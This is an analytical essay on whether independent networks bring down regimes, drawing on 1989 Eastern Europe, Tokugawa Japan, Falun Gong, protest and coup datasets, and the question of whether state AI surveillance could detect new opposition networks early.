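There is very good evidence from Poland that independent networks survived in the gaps of communist rule. Popular histories of 1989 often merge this with the claim that these networks brought communist rule down, which would require showing that it would have lasted without them.

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks communist rule would have collapsed almost everywhere even without the dissidents. In *Uncivil Society* (2009) he argues that, outside Poland, the communist establishment "brought down its own system" and that historians have invented a role for the opposition. He compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. Garton Ash, who was in many of the crowds of 1989, replied in the New York Review of Books that states can carry heavy debts for a long time. He thinks East Germany could have survived for years if the Soviet Union had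 kept supporting it.

Garton Ash also objects that people in a bank run have no leaders and no idea of a better bank. In Prague, Havel and others founded Civic Forum two days after police attacked a student march in November 1989. It backed a general strike and negotiated with the government, and by the end of the year Havel was president. Garton Ash argues that organizations can form this quickly where even a tiny opposition already exists. On this view, Charter 77 was more important than its small membership suggests, because it gave the crowds people they could trust to speak for them.

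Most scholars give great weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985. In August 1989, when Mazowiecki was trying to form his government, the head of the Polish Communist Party telephoned Gorbachev, who said that another period of martial law was impossible. Gorbachev wanted trade and technology from the West and did not think keeping East European communists in office was worth the risk of losing them. He also expected change to stop at the Soviet border. According to Garton Ash's account of research by Mark Kramer, influence ran mostly from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe until 1988, and mostly the other way from 1990, as the Baltic peoples and others followed the East European example. Years later, Gorbachev told the historian Robert Conquest that he would "probably not" have done the same had he known the outcome.

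In the fourth volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (2013), Mann also attributes the Soviet collapse mainly to decisions at the top. Gorbachev and his allies began reforms to save socialism, but the reforms weakened the party that held the state together. Popular pressure grew once they had relaxed controls, and it was stronger in Poland and among some of the non-Russian nationalities than in Russia itself. This account agrees with Mann's 1984 remark that Soviet factions couldn't organize outside the centre, but it makes the Soviet Union weaker evidence that gaps destroy regimes. Mann's argument doesn't depend on the Soviet case showing this, since he told Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann*, that the four sources of power interact in contingent ways and that other outcomes are always possible.

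Solidarity's own history supports the same conclusion. It had nearly 10 million members when Jaruzelski defeated it in a fortnight in 1981, but it was much smaller when it won in 1989. The explanation must therefore lie largely in what had happened to the regime. The economy was worse, and the government had failed to win consent for reform without Solidarity. Soviet policy had also changed. Soviet records suggest that by December 1981 Moscow had already decided against an invasion, but it was pressing Jaruzelski to crush the union himself. By 1989 Gorbachev was telling Polish communists to settle.

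The dissidents still mattered. Without Solidarity, a Polish government in trouble might have replaced its leader and raised wages, as it had in 1970. Instead it held an election, and its defeat showed people in neighbouring countries that Soviet troops would not intervene. Regimes with weaker oppositions then fell within months, which shows that a strong network was not necessary in every country, but those regimes might have lasted longer if the Polish government had not lost power first.

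On the day of the Polish election, Chinese troops were killing protesters in Beijing. China's leaders had their own army and did not depend on a foreign power to keep them in office. Garton Ash thinks the massacre made both sides in Eastern Europe more anxious to avoid violence. The Chinese Communist Party systematically studied the European collapse to avoid the same fate.

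## Is this a general pattern, or do we remember only the successes?

The Beijing protesters of 1989 had an independent workers' federation too, but far fewer people have heard of it than of Solidarity. Merchants, Christians and Polish trade unionists left plenty of evidence because they lasted, so anyone who starts from them may exaggerate how often such networks succeed. Critics can also object that "gap" is just the name historians give, after the event, to wherever a change began. And new networks may get the credit for removing rulers when insiders, foreign armies or creditors did it.

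### Choosing cases by their results

Mann's method is open to the objection that it favors successes. In his 2012 preface, Mann explains that he kept his history manageable by following the "leading edge of power", the most advanced civilizations of each period. Regions that fell behind largely dropped out of his account, along with any networks that had formed and failed there.

The title of Goldstone (2006), *A historical, not comparative, method*, comes from Mann's own remark that his principal method had been historical rather than comparative sociology. Goldstone thinks this approach produced major advances in explaining how states develop, but also caused problems in Mann's theory of how the modern world emerged. One problem, as Schroeder recalls in a later volume on Mann, was that the theory left out scientific knowledge. Mann concedes that he neglected the scientific revolution, but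 doesn't consider this a major defect because he thinks science depended on markets, on competing states and armies, and on religious ideas.

Several historians argue that Britain overtook China's lower Yangzi region only in the nineteenth century, because it happened to have coal near its industries and colonies across the Atlantic. If they are right, the self-governing towns of medieval Europe matter much less to Europe's later rise than Mann supposed. Mann replies that by 1700 England was already mining five times as much coal as the rest of the world combined, and he cites an estimate that trade with the New World added only about 1% of GDP a year to British resources. These figures support his view that Europe's advantage began early, but they don't show that it began in the gaps between established powers, since landlords and kings could also have produced an early lead.

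The best way to correct for selection bias is to start from a list that includes the networks that failed. A list of the Roman Empire's religious networks in AD 150 would have included the worshippers of Mithras, who met in small groups from Syria to northern Britain. Their cult had largely disappeared by the early fifth century. Many of its members were soldiers and imperial officials, so it may have depended more on the state than the Christian churches did. That would fit Mann's theory, but a single comparison isn't enough to establish it.

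### Could anything count as a gap?

Kiser (2006), in *Mann's microfoundations*, warns that historical sociologists who let people act from interest, habit, emotion or principle can always find a motive to fit what someone did. Kiser was writing about motives, but the same danger applies to gaps in rulers' control. If the only evidence that rulers had weak control somewhere is that people organized there, calling it a gap doesn't explain why they organized.

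The problem also affects praise that Mann quotes from the historian William Sewell, who called Mann's first volume a model of how to write about events. Sewell defines events as the rare happenings that significantly transform social structures, so nobody can recognize one until its results are known.

We can avoid circular reasoning by identifying places where control is weak before a movement emerges. Polish peasants owned most of the farmland and the Catholic Church ran a university years before KOR formed, so a visitor in 1970 could have named both as places where the party's control was weak. It is harder to say what that visitor should have predicted.

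Mann's replies don't remove the difficulty. In *The sources of social power revisited* (Mann 2006), he admits that he had long avoided reflecting on his methodology and thanks the sociologist Joseph Bryant for revealing it to him and defending it. He says the four power networks have some causal autonomy, but are too closely entwined for this to amount to "logics of development". Yet in *Empires, globalizations, and historical sociology*, an interview with Jerónimo (2013), he says that each source of power has "a different internal logic of development". The difference matters because we could base predictions on a network's own logic, and without one we may only be able to tell a story about what happened.

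In the 2012 preface, Mann offers a model instead of universal laws. That is a legitimate choice, and his complaint that rival theories are much simpler than social reality is often fair. But it limits what anyone can infer from his work about the future. Schroeder makes a related criticism, that Mann's account of modern Europe may be close to the truth but does not take us from history to a theory of society.

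### Insiders, war and debt

Mann gives some support to the view that insiders cause most of the change. In the 2012 preface, he says that changes in one source of power mostly come from that source's own past. To explain the rise of the modern state, he would look first at earlier politics. By the same reasoning, to explain why a state fell, we would look first inside it.

Mann's later volumes also give more room to leaders and accidents. He told Jerónimo that studying modern decisions in detail had made him more aware of how emotional and irrational people can be, and that a few leaders in a crisis can change the course of history. Adam Tooze, reviewing the third volume in New Left Review, notes that the two world wars and the Great Depression dominate it. Mann writes in the preface that neither communism nor fascism would have become important without the world wars. The Bolsheviks had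 organized for years in exile and underground, but the army might have stopped them if a losing war had not broken it.

Syria is a recent example. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group, governed much of the north-western province of Idlib from 2017, running its own administration and collecting taxes. Turkish troops nearby made it risky for President Bashar al-Assad to retake the area. In late November 2024 the group attacked, and within two weeks it held Damascus. By almost any definition, it had grown in a gap in Assad's control. But his army was also badly paid and demoralized, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had just weakened his Lebanese ally Hezbollah. The group's growth in Idlib therefore explains who replaced Assad better than it explains why his army collapsed.

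A larger sample comes from the political scientist Milan Svolik, who examined how dictators lost office between 1946 and 2008. He found 303 who left by unconstitutional means he could clearly identify.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
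| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups have become less common since the Cold War but have not disappeared. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a dataset by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne that records 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. That total includes coups against elected governments as well as dictators.

These counts suggest that a dictator should worry more about his generals than about crowds, but they record only who finally removed him, and insiders often act because of what outsiders have done. Edward Gierek's colleagues removed him as head of the Polish Communist Party within a week of the Gdańsk agreement in 1980, but hardly anyone would explain his fall without mentioning the strikes. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit seized power after weeks of youth-led protests about water and electricity cuts, so calling it a coup is accurate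 but leaves out the protesters' role.

Svolik also counts leaders, whereas Mann's argument is about how power is organized. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) come closer to measuring that. They identify every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and record how each regime ended and what replaced it. In their data, a change of leader left the regime in place roughly half the time, and most regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy.

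### How Japan suppressed Christianity

Some regimes have broken up growing networks. Jesuit missionaries reached Japan in 1549, when warring lords controlled the country and several wanted trade with the Portuguese. By 1614 there were perhaps 300,000 Japanese Christians, about 2% of the population. Stark's curve gives a similar share for the Roman Empire in 250, just before Decius began his persecution.

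The Tokugawa shoguns, hereditary military rulers who took power in 1603, believed Christians had a loyalty outside Japan. In 1614 they ordered the missionaries out and banned the religion nationwide. At first they relied heavily on public executions, including those of 55 people at Nagasaki in 1622. But crowds of believers came to watch and collected relics, so officials increasingly tried to make Christians renounce their faith. In 1633 they hung Cristóvão Ferreira, the senior Jesuit in Japan, upside down in a pit. He gave in after several hours and later helped to interrogate other priests, doing the church more harm than if he had died in the pit.

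In the winter of 1637–38, tens of thousands of peasants, many of them Christian, rebelled at Shimabara and Amakusa in western Japan over taxes and persecution. The shogunate needed an army of more than 100,000 to defeat them and killed nearly everyone who had held out in Hara Castle. It then expelled the Portuguese, and in 1640 it executed 61 members of a mission from Macau that had come to ask it to resume trade. It could do without Portuguese trade because Dutch and Chinese merchants would supply most of the same goods without bringing missionaries.

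Routine checks did more than executions to keep Christianity from recovering. Each household had to register with a Buddhist temple, whose priest certified that its members were not Christian. By the 1670s villages across Japan were compiling these registers, usually every year. In parts of the south-west, officials made people tread on an image of Christ or Mary. Households also belonged to groups of about five that shared responsibility for one another's conduct. If a family hid a Christian priest, its neighbours might be punished too, and anyone who reported the priest could claim a reward in silver.

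In the earlier growth-and-exposure model, mutual responsibility raises h, the yearly risk that each member adds, because it gives every neighbour a reason to inform. It also lowers g by making recruiting more dangerous. The shogunate needed very few officials of its own for this, since priests and villagers did most of the checking. The villagers paid for it through temple fees, and some priests exploited their power to refuse a certificate.

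The arrangement failed where the neighbours were all Christians. In villages such as Urakami, near Nagasaki, a five-household group could as easily protect its members as denounce them. They had no priests, so laymen baptized the children, kept the calendar of feasts and passed on prayers by heart. Officials still arrested about 600 people in the Ōmura domain in 1657 and executed some 400. But when they found about 5,000 suspects on the Amakusa islands in 1805, they decided the suspects had merely followed mistaken customs, and released them once they promised to stop. The domain would have lost a great deal of rice by punishing so many farmers.

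In March 1865 a group of villagers from Urakami visited a new French church in Nagasaki and quietly told the priest that they shared his faith. Tens of thousands of hidden Christians remained in Japan after more than two centuries with hardly any contact with the church abroad. They had no part in the fall of the shogunate three years later. Samurai from powerful domains within the existing order were mainly responsible, at a time when Western warships had exposed the shogunate's weakness. The new government kept persecuting the Christians. It exiled about 3,400 people from Urakami, more than 600 of whom died, and stopped enforcing the ban on Christianity only in 1873, under pressure from Western governments.

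The survival of Japan's Christians therefore supports the claim that a regime can rarely close every gap. But their case is evidence against the idea that any network that survives in a gap will eventually matter to the rulers. They had to stay few, poor and inconspicuous to survive, and a network like that can't outflank a regime.

### Falun Gong after April 1999

Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement that combines slow exercises with moral teaching, grew much faster and in plain view. Its founder, Li Hongzhi, began teaching in public in 1992, when millions of Chinese were practising similar exercises, known as qigong, with official encouragement. Li's movement belonged to the state's qigong association until 1996. Followers met in parks, and volunteers ran the practice sites. An official estimate before the ban put their number at 70 million. The government later said there had been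 only about 2 million, which suited its claim that the movement was marginal.

On 25 April 1999, more than 10,000 Falun Gong followers stood quietly around Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, to protest against arrests in nearby Tianjin. The Communist Party had known about the group's exercises for years, but Jiang Zemin was alarmed that so many people could gather at the centre of government without the police stopping them, and that some of them were party members. In June the party set up a special agency, the 610 Office, and in July it banned the movement.

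The police first arrested the main organizers, who were easy to identify because the movement had never been secret. Employers, schools and neighbourhood committees then pressed ordinary followers to sign statements renouncing it. Those who refused could lose their jobs or pensions, or spend years in a labour camp. In 2000, the Wall Street Journal reporter Ian Johnson described how officials in the city of Weifang had to pay fines when followers from their area reached Beijing to protest. The officials passed the fines down to local police, who beat detainees to stop them from going to Beijing, and at least one woman, Chen Zixiu, died.

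These fines worked much like the five-household groups, since Beijing didn't need to watch everyone if it could fine local officials for what they missed. The fines also help explain the violence, because a policeman who would lose money over a single protester had a reason to go further than any written order. Overseas followers have listed more than 5,000 deaths. Outsiders can't check most of these, but human rights organizations and journalists have documented torture and deaths in custody.

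Open protest in Beijing had largely ended by 2002. Public sympathy had also fallen, especially after five people set themselves on fire in Tiananmen Square in January 2001. The government said they were followers, which the movement denies. Inside China, small groups went on printing leaflets at home. In 2017 the advocacy organization Freedom House estimated that between 7 and 20 million people there still practised, a wide range because a network that has to hide is hard to count.

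Li, the movement's leader, had moved to the United States before the ban, so the police couldn't reach him. Followers abroad founded a newspaper, *The Epoch Times*, and a dance company that tours the world. These followers are well organized and strongly opposed to the Communist Party, but most of their audience lives outside China.

Falun Gong's followers supplied nothing that officials needed, unlike the owners of private firms in China, who as a class became too useful for the party to do without. The movement had extensive and intensive power in Mann's sense, because it covered the whole country and inspired great commitment. That frightened the government, but the followers had no weapons, no territory and no way to stop production, so they couldn't make it bargain.

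### Mass protest and revolutionary regimes

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has compiled the best-known data on mass campaigns. In that data, governments almost always gave way when 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event, a finding that activists have adopted as a "golden rule," according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Chenoweth acknowledges exceptions, including Bahrain's failed uprising of 2011. In Kuran's model, people join a protest once it looks like winning, so a huge crowd may be partly a sign that the government is already losing, not just a cause of its defeat.

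*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) presents the latest version of Chenoweth's full dataset. It covers, from 1945 to 2013, 389 violent and nonviolent campaigns that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Shay find that far more people joined the nonviolent campaigns, but that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001.

More recent figures show success rates falling but differ on how far. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that under 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Her research centre, the Nonviolent Action Lab, says that movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. The two sources presumably cover different movements or years, so the decline is more certain than the current rate. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to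 the movements themselves, which have become smaller and rely more on marches than on strikes. Marches show rulers how many people oppose them but don't withhold something they need, as strikes do.

The 8% figure is also a useful check on Mann's claim, in the 2012 preface, that state armies have rarely defeated guerrillas since the Second World War. Both could be true, because many rebels neither win nor lose for decades. But people remember the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban more easily than they remember rebels who achieved little.

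Chenoweth's dataset also has a selection problem. It includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 observed participants, so it leaves out networks that the police broke up when they had fifty members. Those early failures would be the most useful cases for judging whether rulers can close gaps.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way study the regimes instead of the protesters. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), they identify 20 autocracies since 1900 that began in violent social revolution, including those in the Soviet Union, China, Cuba and Iran. About 70% lasted at least 30 years, compared with about 20% of other autocracies. They argue that revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which provokes wars. The regimes that survive these wars emerge with united leaders and loyal security forces, and they have also destroyed independent centres of power such as churches, landowners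 and the old army.

This is evidence that closing gaps helps a regime last, though Levitsky and Way don't use Mann's terms. The effect is hard to isolate because the same regimes also had loyal armies, and the wars that strengthened some of them destroyed others, such as the communist government in Hungary that fell after 133 days in 1919. Levitsky and Way's cases also suggest that successful networks can make it harder for later ones to grow. The Chinese communists spent years building an army and a government in poor rural areas that their enemies could not fully control, and once in power they made sure that nobody else could do the same.

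### Decades and centuries

Nearly all these data cover the period since 1900, and most begin after 1945. Mann's main cases took much longer than that. About 280 years separate the death of Jesus from Constantine's conversion, and European merchants needed several centuries to build a capitalist economy. Falun Gong is now 34 years old. When Christianity was that age, in AD 64, Nero was executing Christians in Rome and there were only a little over 2,000 Christians in total by Stark's curve, so nobody had good reason to expect a Christian emperor.

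Protest research uses an even stricter standard of success. In their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan generally required a campaign to reach its goal within a year of its peak. Solidarity, the largest opposition movement in the Soviet bloc, reached its peak membership in 1981 and took office in 1989, so someone who stopped counting in 1982 would have recorded it as a failure.

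But we can still learn about rare events from a short record if it covers enough countries. Suppose that in any year an autocracy had a 0.5% chance of losing power to a network from the gaps. A single regime would have about a 14% chance of falling this way within 30 years, and a 78% chance within 300. Geddes and colleagues have 4,587 observations, each of one country in one year, so we would expect about 23 such cases. If careful coding found none, the 0.5% estimate would almost certainly be too high.

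This reasoning assumes that the chance is the same every year. If a network needs a century to grow, hardly any of these regimes would have lasted long enough for one to mature, and we could learn little from 65 years of data. We can therefore use modern data to test whether networks often bring down regimes quickly, but we can't learn much from it about slow growth, or about a network that outlives several regimes while changing how all of them govern.

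But defenders of Mann can't rely on this point indefinitely. If they explain every failure by saying that not enough time has passed, no evidence could count against the theory.

### A claim that could fail

Testing the idea requires a list of networks made before anyone knew how they would turn out. Secret police sometimes made such lists. On 1 June 1989 the East German Ministry for State Security reported about 160 opposition groups in the country, with around 2,500 people involved and perhaps 60 in the hard core. Its officers were listing threats, so they included groups that no historian would otherwise remember. Similar lists from other countries and decades would give researchers a sample not chosen for its successes, though it would omit any networks the police had missed.

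The researcher would then use documents written before the outcome to score how independent each network was. The score would depend on whether the network had its own income, who chose its leaders, and whether members could keep records, train newcomers and settle disputes without officials. It would also depend on whether the network could have continued if the police had arrested its ten most important people, and whether part of it was abroad. A separate score would measure how much the rulers needed what the network provided and how easily they could have got it elsewhere. Falun Gong in 1998 would have scored quite high on independence but close to zero on the rulers' need for it.

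The outcome also needs a definition and a deadline. A reasonable version of Mann's claim for modern states might be:

*Where a network is independent and the rulers need what it provides, they are more likely to lose exclusive control of at least one of the four sources of power within 30 years than the rulers of similar states without such a network.*

A lasting bargain, such as a legal trade union that officials can't dissolve, would count as a loss of exclusive control, but absorption on the rulers' terms would not, as when the Chinese Communist Party admitted business owners. Constantine's conversion would be harder to code, because he absorbed a church that later emperors could not fully control, and because Heather would attribute much of its later growth to the emperors themselves. The coders would need a rule for such cases before they saw the results.

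The claim would fail if states with strong independent networks did no worse at keeping control than similar states without them. It would also fail if the difference disappeared once researchers adjusted for lost wars, debt and splits among the rulers. But a network can cause a split, as Polish strikers did in 1980, and adjusting for that split would hide part of the network's effect.

East Germany already refutes a stronger claim, that regimes fall only where such networks exist.

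## Could AI monitoring detect new networks before they grow?

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, could list 160 opposition groups in June 1989 because it had spent four decades getting people to watch others. AI monitoring, which means using AI to collect, link and interpret records of what people say and do, could give a government similar knowledge with far fewer employees. For Mann's theory, it matters whether such a government could find a network while it was small, and whether officials could then do anything about it.

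### Watching people by hand

By 1988 the Stasi had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. That was about one full-time employee for every 180 of East Germany's roughly 16.4 million people. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's finding that about one East German in a hundred was an informer in 1989, and that most informers acted mainly out of political conviction.

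Much of the work was handling information. Officers steamed open letters, typed up tape recordings and kept card indexes. The surviving files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves. An officer who wondered whether two suspects knew each other might have to find and read both files.

The political scientist Minxin Pei examined China's equivalent in *The Sentinel State* (2024), using yearbooks and gazetteers that local governments publish about their own work. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. That is close to the East German share, but China's secret police is much smaller relative to population. The Diplomat (2024) reports Pei's estimate that the main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population,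 it would have 8.4 million.

Pei attributes the difference to the Communist Party's reach. It has cells in factories and villages, and it can help or ruin almost anyone's career, so it can get people to inform without putting them on the payroll. Most of what they report has little to do with dissidents. Pei says in an interview, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), that only about 3% of it counts as "enemy intelligence", such as what a Falun Gong follower is planning. The police also run their own spies. A police gazette from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10% of them infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries.

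Two official watch lists in China cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Most of these people are not political suspects. Political suspects make up only about 3% of the list that the police maintain, according to Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"*, and many of the others on it are former prisoners or drug addicts. Around sensitive dates, local officials may assign five people to watch a single target. Doing this for everyone on the two lists would take between 37 and 64 million watchers, but China has only about 2 million uniformed police. Pei therefore thinks the system could break down if another 1% of the population began to protest.

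He also told Cheung that the system "watches over known threats" and cannot foresee unknown ones. New networks are unknown threats almost by definition.

### What AI adds

A human eavesdropper can follow one conversation at a time. Software can now transcribe speech, and a language model can sort millions of messages by meaning instead of searching them for banned words. This makes coded language a weaker defence against monitoring. Chinese internet users used to mock the official policy of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonious", and simple filters missed it.

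Cameras with facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, and phones reveal their owners' locations. Pei says that if you travel from Beijing to Shanghai, the police there will know where you are as soon as you turn on your phone.

Computers also link records that an officer once had to look up separately. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how the Golden Shield Project, China's national police information system, does this. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the system alerts police in the person's home district, who send officers to stop the journey. This requires little machine intelligence, because someone has already put the petitioner on a list.

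Following up a suspicion used to take the most time. An AI system can now compare a flagged person's messages, travel and payments, check the same records for that person's contacts, and write a summary for an officer. Much less public evidence exists on how well police forces do this than on how many cameras they buy. Pei stresses that most reporting on Chinese surveillance relies on procurement records, which show what equipment the police bought but not how they use it.

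Some of the newer deployments are nevertheless fairly well documented. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Sfera in Russia and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. Sfera identifies faces on the Moscow metro, and the Russian police have used it to detain protesters. The Chinese platform combines records on the residents of Xinjiang and tells officials whom to investigate. In all six countries, Sania and colleagues looked for design choices that help governments repress people, such as pooling administrative records for police use and requiring human oversight that staff do not carry out. They found such features in democracies too. Their sources are public documents about partly secret systems, so the comparison can describe how the systems work but can't measure how many networks they have broken up.

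This work now also involves language models. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on an unsecured database of 133,000 examples of Chinese text, which somebody had used to make a language model flag sensitive posts. The highest-priority topics included pollution, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which have led to protests in China. It is unclear who built the database. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would check the travel of Uyghurs and others against police records. This shows that at least one official wanted such a system, but not that anyone had built it.

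### What earlier studies found

The best quantitative evidence comes from China and covers the years before 2021, when language models were not yet cheap and capable. The oldest of the three main studies is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). During the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded 3.67 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors had read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. About 13% had disappeared, most within a day.

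King and colleagues wanted to know whether the censors removed criticism of the government or anything that might bring people together. They compared the censorship rate during 87 sudden bursts of discussion with the usual rate for each topic. The rate rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event behind the burst might lead to collective action, but fell by one point when people were discussing government policy and by four for other news. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the censors deleted posts spreading a false rumour that iodized salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops. They also deleted local posts praising Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported but who had a record of organizing people.

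The censors were looking for signs of independent organization and paid less attention to what people thought. A ruler applying Mann's theory would do something close to this. But the study could not include posts that people were too frightened to write or that filters blocked before publication. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes tighter censorship of the media and the internet after Xi came to power in late 2012, so critics probably have less freedom now.

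King and colleagues also found that the censors worked largely by hand. A single website might employ up to 1,000 censors, and the government had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors as well. In 2013 the researchers thought no known software could match the censors' accuracy. Language models have made that judgement out of date, so the need for so many human censors is no longer an obstacle.

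Xu studied how surveillance changes what rulers do offline. He argues that dictators can't easily tell radicals from people with milder complaints, because both hide their opinions, as in Kuran's theory, so they buy general goodwill with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them costs less than buying that goodwill, and rulers can spend less on everyone else.

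Chinese counties acquired the Golden Shield systems at different times, which let Xu test this. He compared the change in counties with a working system to the change over the same years in counties without one. Spending on public security rose by 3.6% to 11.6% more where the first phase was complete, depending on the statistical method. A second phase added street cameras in about 660 counties and urban districts. Each of these places arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than the others did. The average was only 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Spending on welfare and farming fell, as his theory predicts.

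By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police might already have caught most of the dissidents, which would mean monitoring had worked, or that people had learned to hide, which would mean it had stopped working. Xu cannot tell from his data which explanation is right, so the study doesn't show whether monitoring could still have detected a new network. The list of prisoners is also incomplete, though omissions would distort the result only if they changed differently in the two groups of counties.

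In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) come closest to examining whether AI prevents protest. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. Local police forces bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because places with more AI are often those where officials already expected trouble.

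Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it is unrelated to what the police bought the year before. They estimated how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each place, then compared places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run cities.

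The estimate is not very precise. Two of its four versions are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and many researchers want 5%. The data come from news reports, and police who stop a protest early may also keep it out of the news, though Beraja and colleagues got similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their study also counts events rather than networks, which can survive after they stop demonstrating.

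*AI-tocracy* also found that police forces hired fewer officers after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Pei says high-tech surveillance costs more because somebody has to clean and repair the cameras. Both can be right. The software reduces the need for patrols, but police hiring figures don't include the informants, whom Pei considers the most important part of the system, and nothing in *AI-tocracy* suggests that the party could do without them.

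Research since 2025 has concentrated on how ordinary people respond to surveillance. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese internet users in two experiments. They told some of them that the state uses surveillance to control people and asked about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public places. They argue that people weigh the risks and benefits of each measure instead of accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole. In an earlier talk, summarized in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu presented evidence that digital surveillance deters political participation and can spread quickly because people hardly notice it. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan add that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but the effect fades as they get used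 to it. We can't learn much about committed organizers from surveys of the general public, because organizers are few and unlikely to describe themselves honestly to a stranger.

### Finding 1,000 people among 10 million

Even a very accurate test will mostly flag the wrong people if the people it is meant to find are rare. For example, a region might have 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organizing an illegal network. An AI system that scans everyone's records and correctly classifies 99% of the organizers and 99% of everyone else would flag 990 organizers and about 100,000 other people. Only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an organizer.

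This would have been close to useless to the Stasi. If an officer needed a week to investigate each person, the work would take about 2,000 officers a year. Suppose a second AI system, just as accurate, examines everyone the first one flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first system's. It would flag 980 organizers and about 1,000 other people, whom 40 officers could investigate in a year. At a dollar per AI check, the second round would cost about $101,000. Cheap follow-up therefore matters more than a slightly better first test, because it makes a vague suspicion worth pursuing.

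The calculation depends heavily on the two systems making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same records. A woman who runs a large choir sends messages to dozens of people, collects money from them and books rooms in the evening. If one system mistakes her for an organizer because of this activity, a second system looking at the same messages and payments will probably make the same mistake. The table shows what happens if the second system repeats some of the first one's mistakes and is as accurate as before on everyone else.

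| Test | Organizers flagged | Others flagged | Share who are organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| Second test, unrelated mistakes | 980 | about 1,000 | 49% |
| Second test, 10% of mistakes repeated | 980 | about 10,900 | 8% |
| Second test, 50% of mistakes repeated | 980 | about 50,500 | 2% |

A third and fourth system would not clear the choir leader either if they used the same data. The police would need a different kind of evidence, such as a report from someone who has been to her rehearsals. This is one reason informants remain useful when computers do most of the reading.

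The figure of 99% is also optimistic, because organizers try to look like choir leaders and a real system would miss many more of them. But the police might still uncover the network by starting from one organizer they have already caught. Suppose her phone contains 200 contacts, 10 of whom are also organizers. The same test, applied once to these contacts, would flag about 10 organizers and only 2 other people. It works better here because organizers know one another, so they are much more common among her contacts than in the whole population. AI monitoring should therefore be much better at unravelling a known network than at discovering a new one, which agrees with Pei's remark about known threats. In the earlier growth-and-exposure model, AI monitoring would raise each member's yearly risk, h, and make it more likely that one exposure destroys the whole group.

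A government may not care how many innocent people it flags. According to an internal bulletin that journalists obtained in 2019, the platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training, and arrested another 706. A ruler who will detain most of the people on a list has little need for a second test. But mass detention takes guards, buildings and money, and it gives people less reason to obey, since obedience no longer keeps them safe. China has done this to Muslims in Xinjiang but not to the population of Shanghai.

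### How people and officials spoil the data

People who know that software is reading their messages will write differently. The records then contain what people think is safe to say, and a system trained on them will learn to recognize caution. It will also have learned to identify threats from earlier arrests. In China these were mostly arrests of petitioners, Falun Gong followers and known dissidents, so the system may overlook a kind of network whose members have not been arrested before.

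Fear also helps rulers. Someone too frightened to complain in a message is probably too frightened to recruit, so a network may grow more slowly even as it becomes harder to see. Rulers still lose warning of how many people would join a protest if it began. They could keep some of that warning by tolerating criticism and punishing only organization, as the censors of 2011 did. But critics also find one another by criticizing, and a more anxious government might decide that the information isn't worth the risk.

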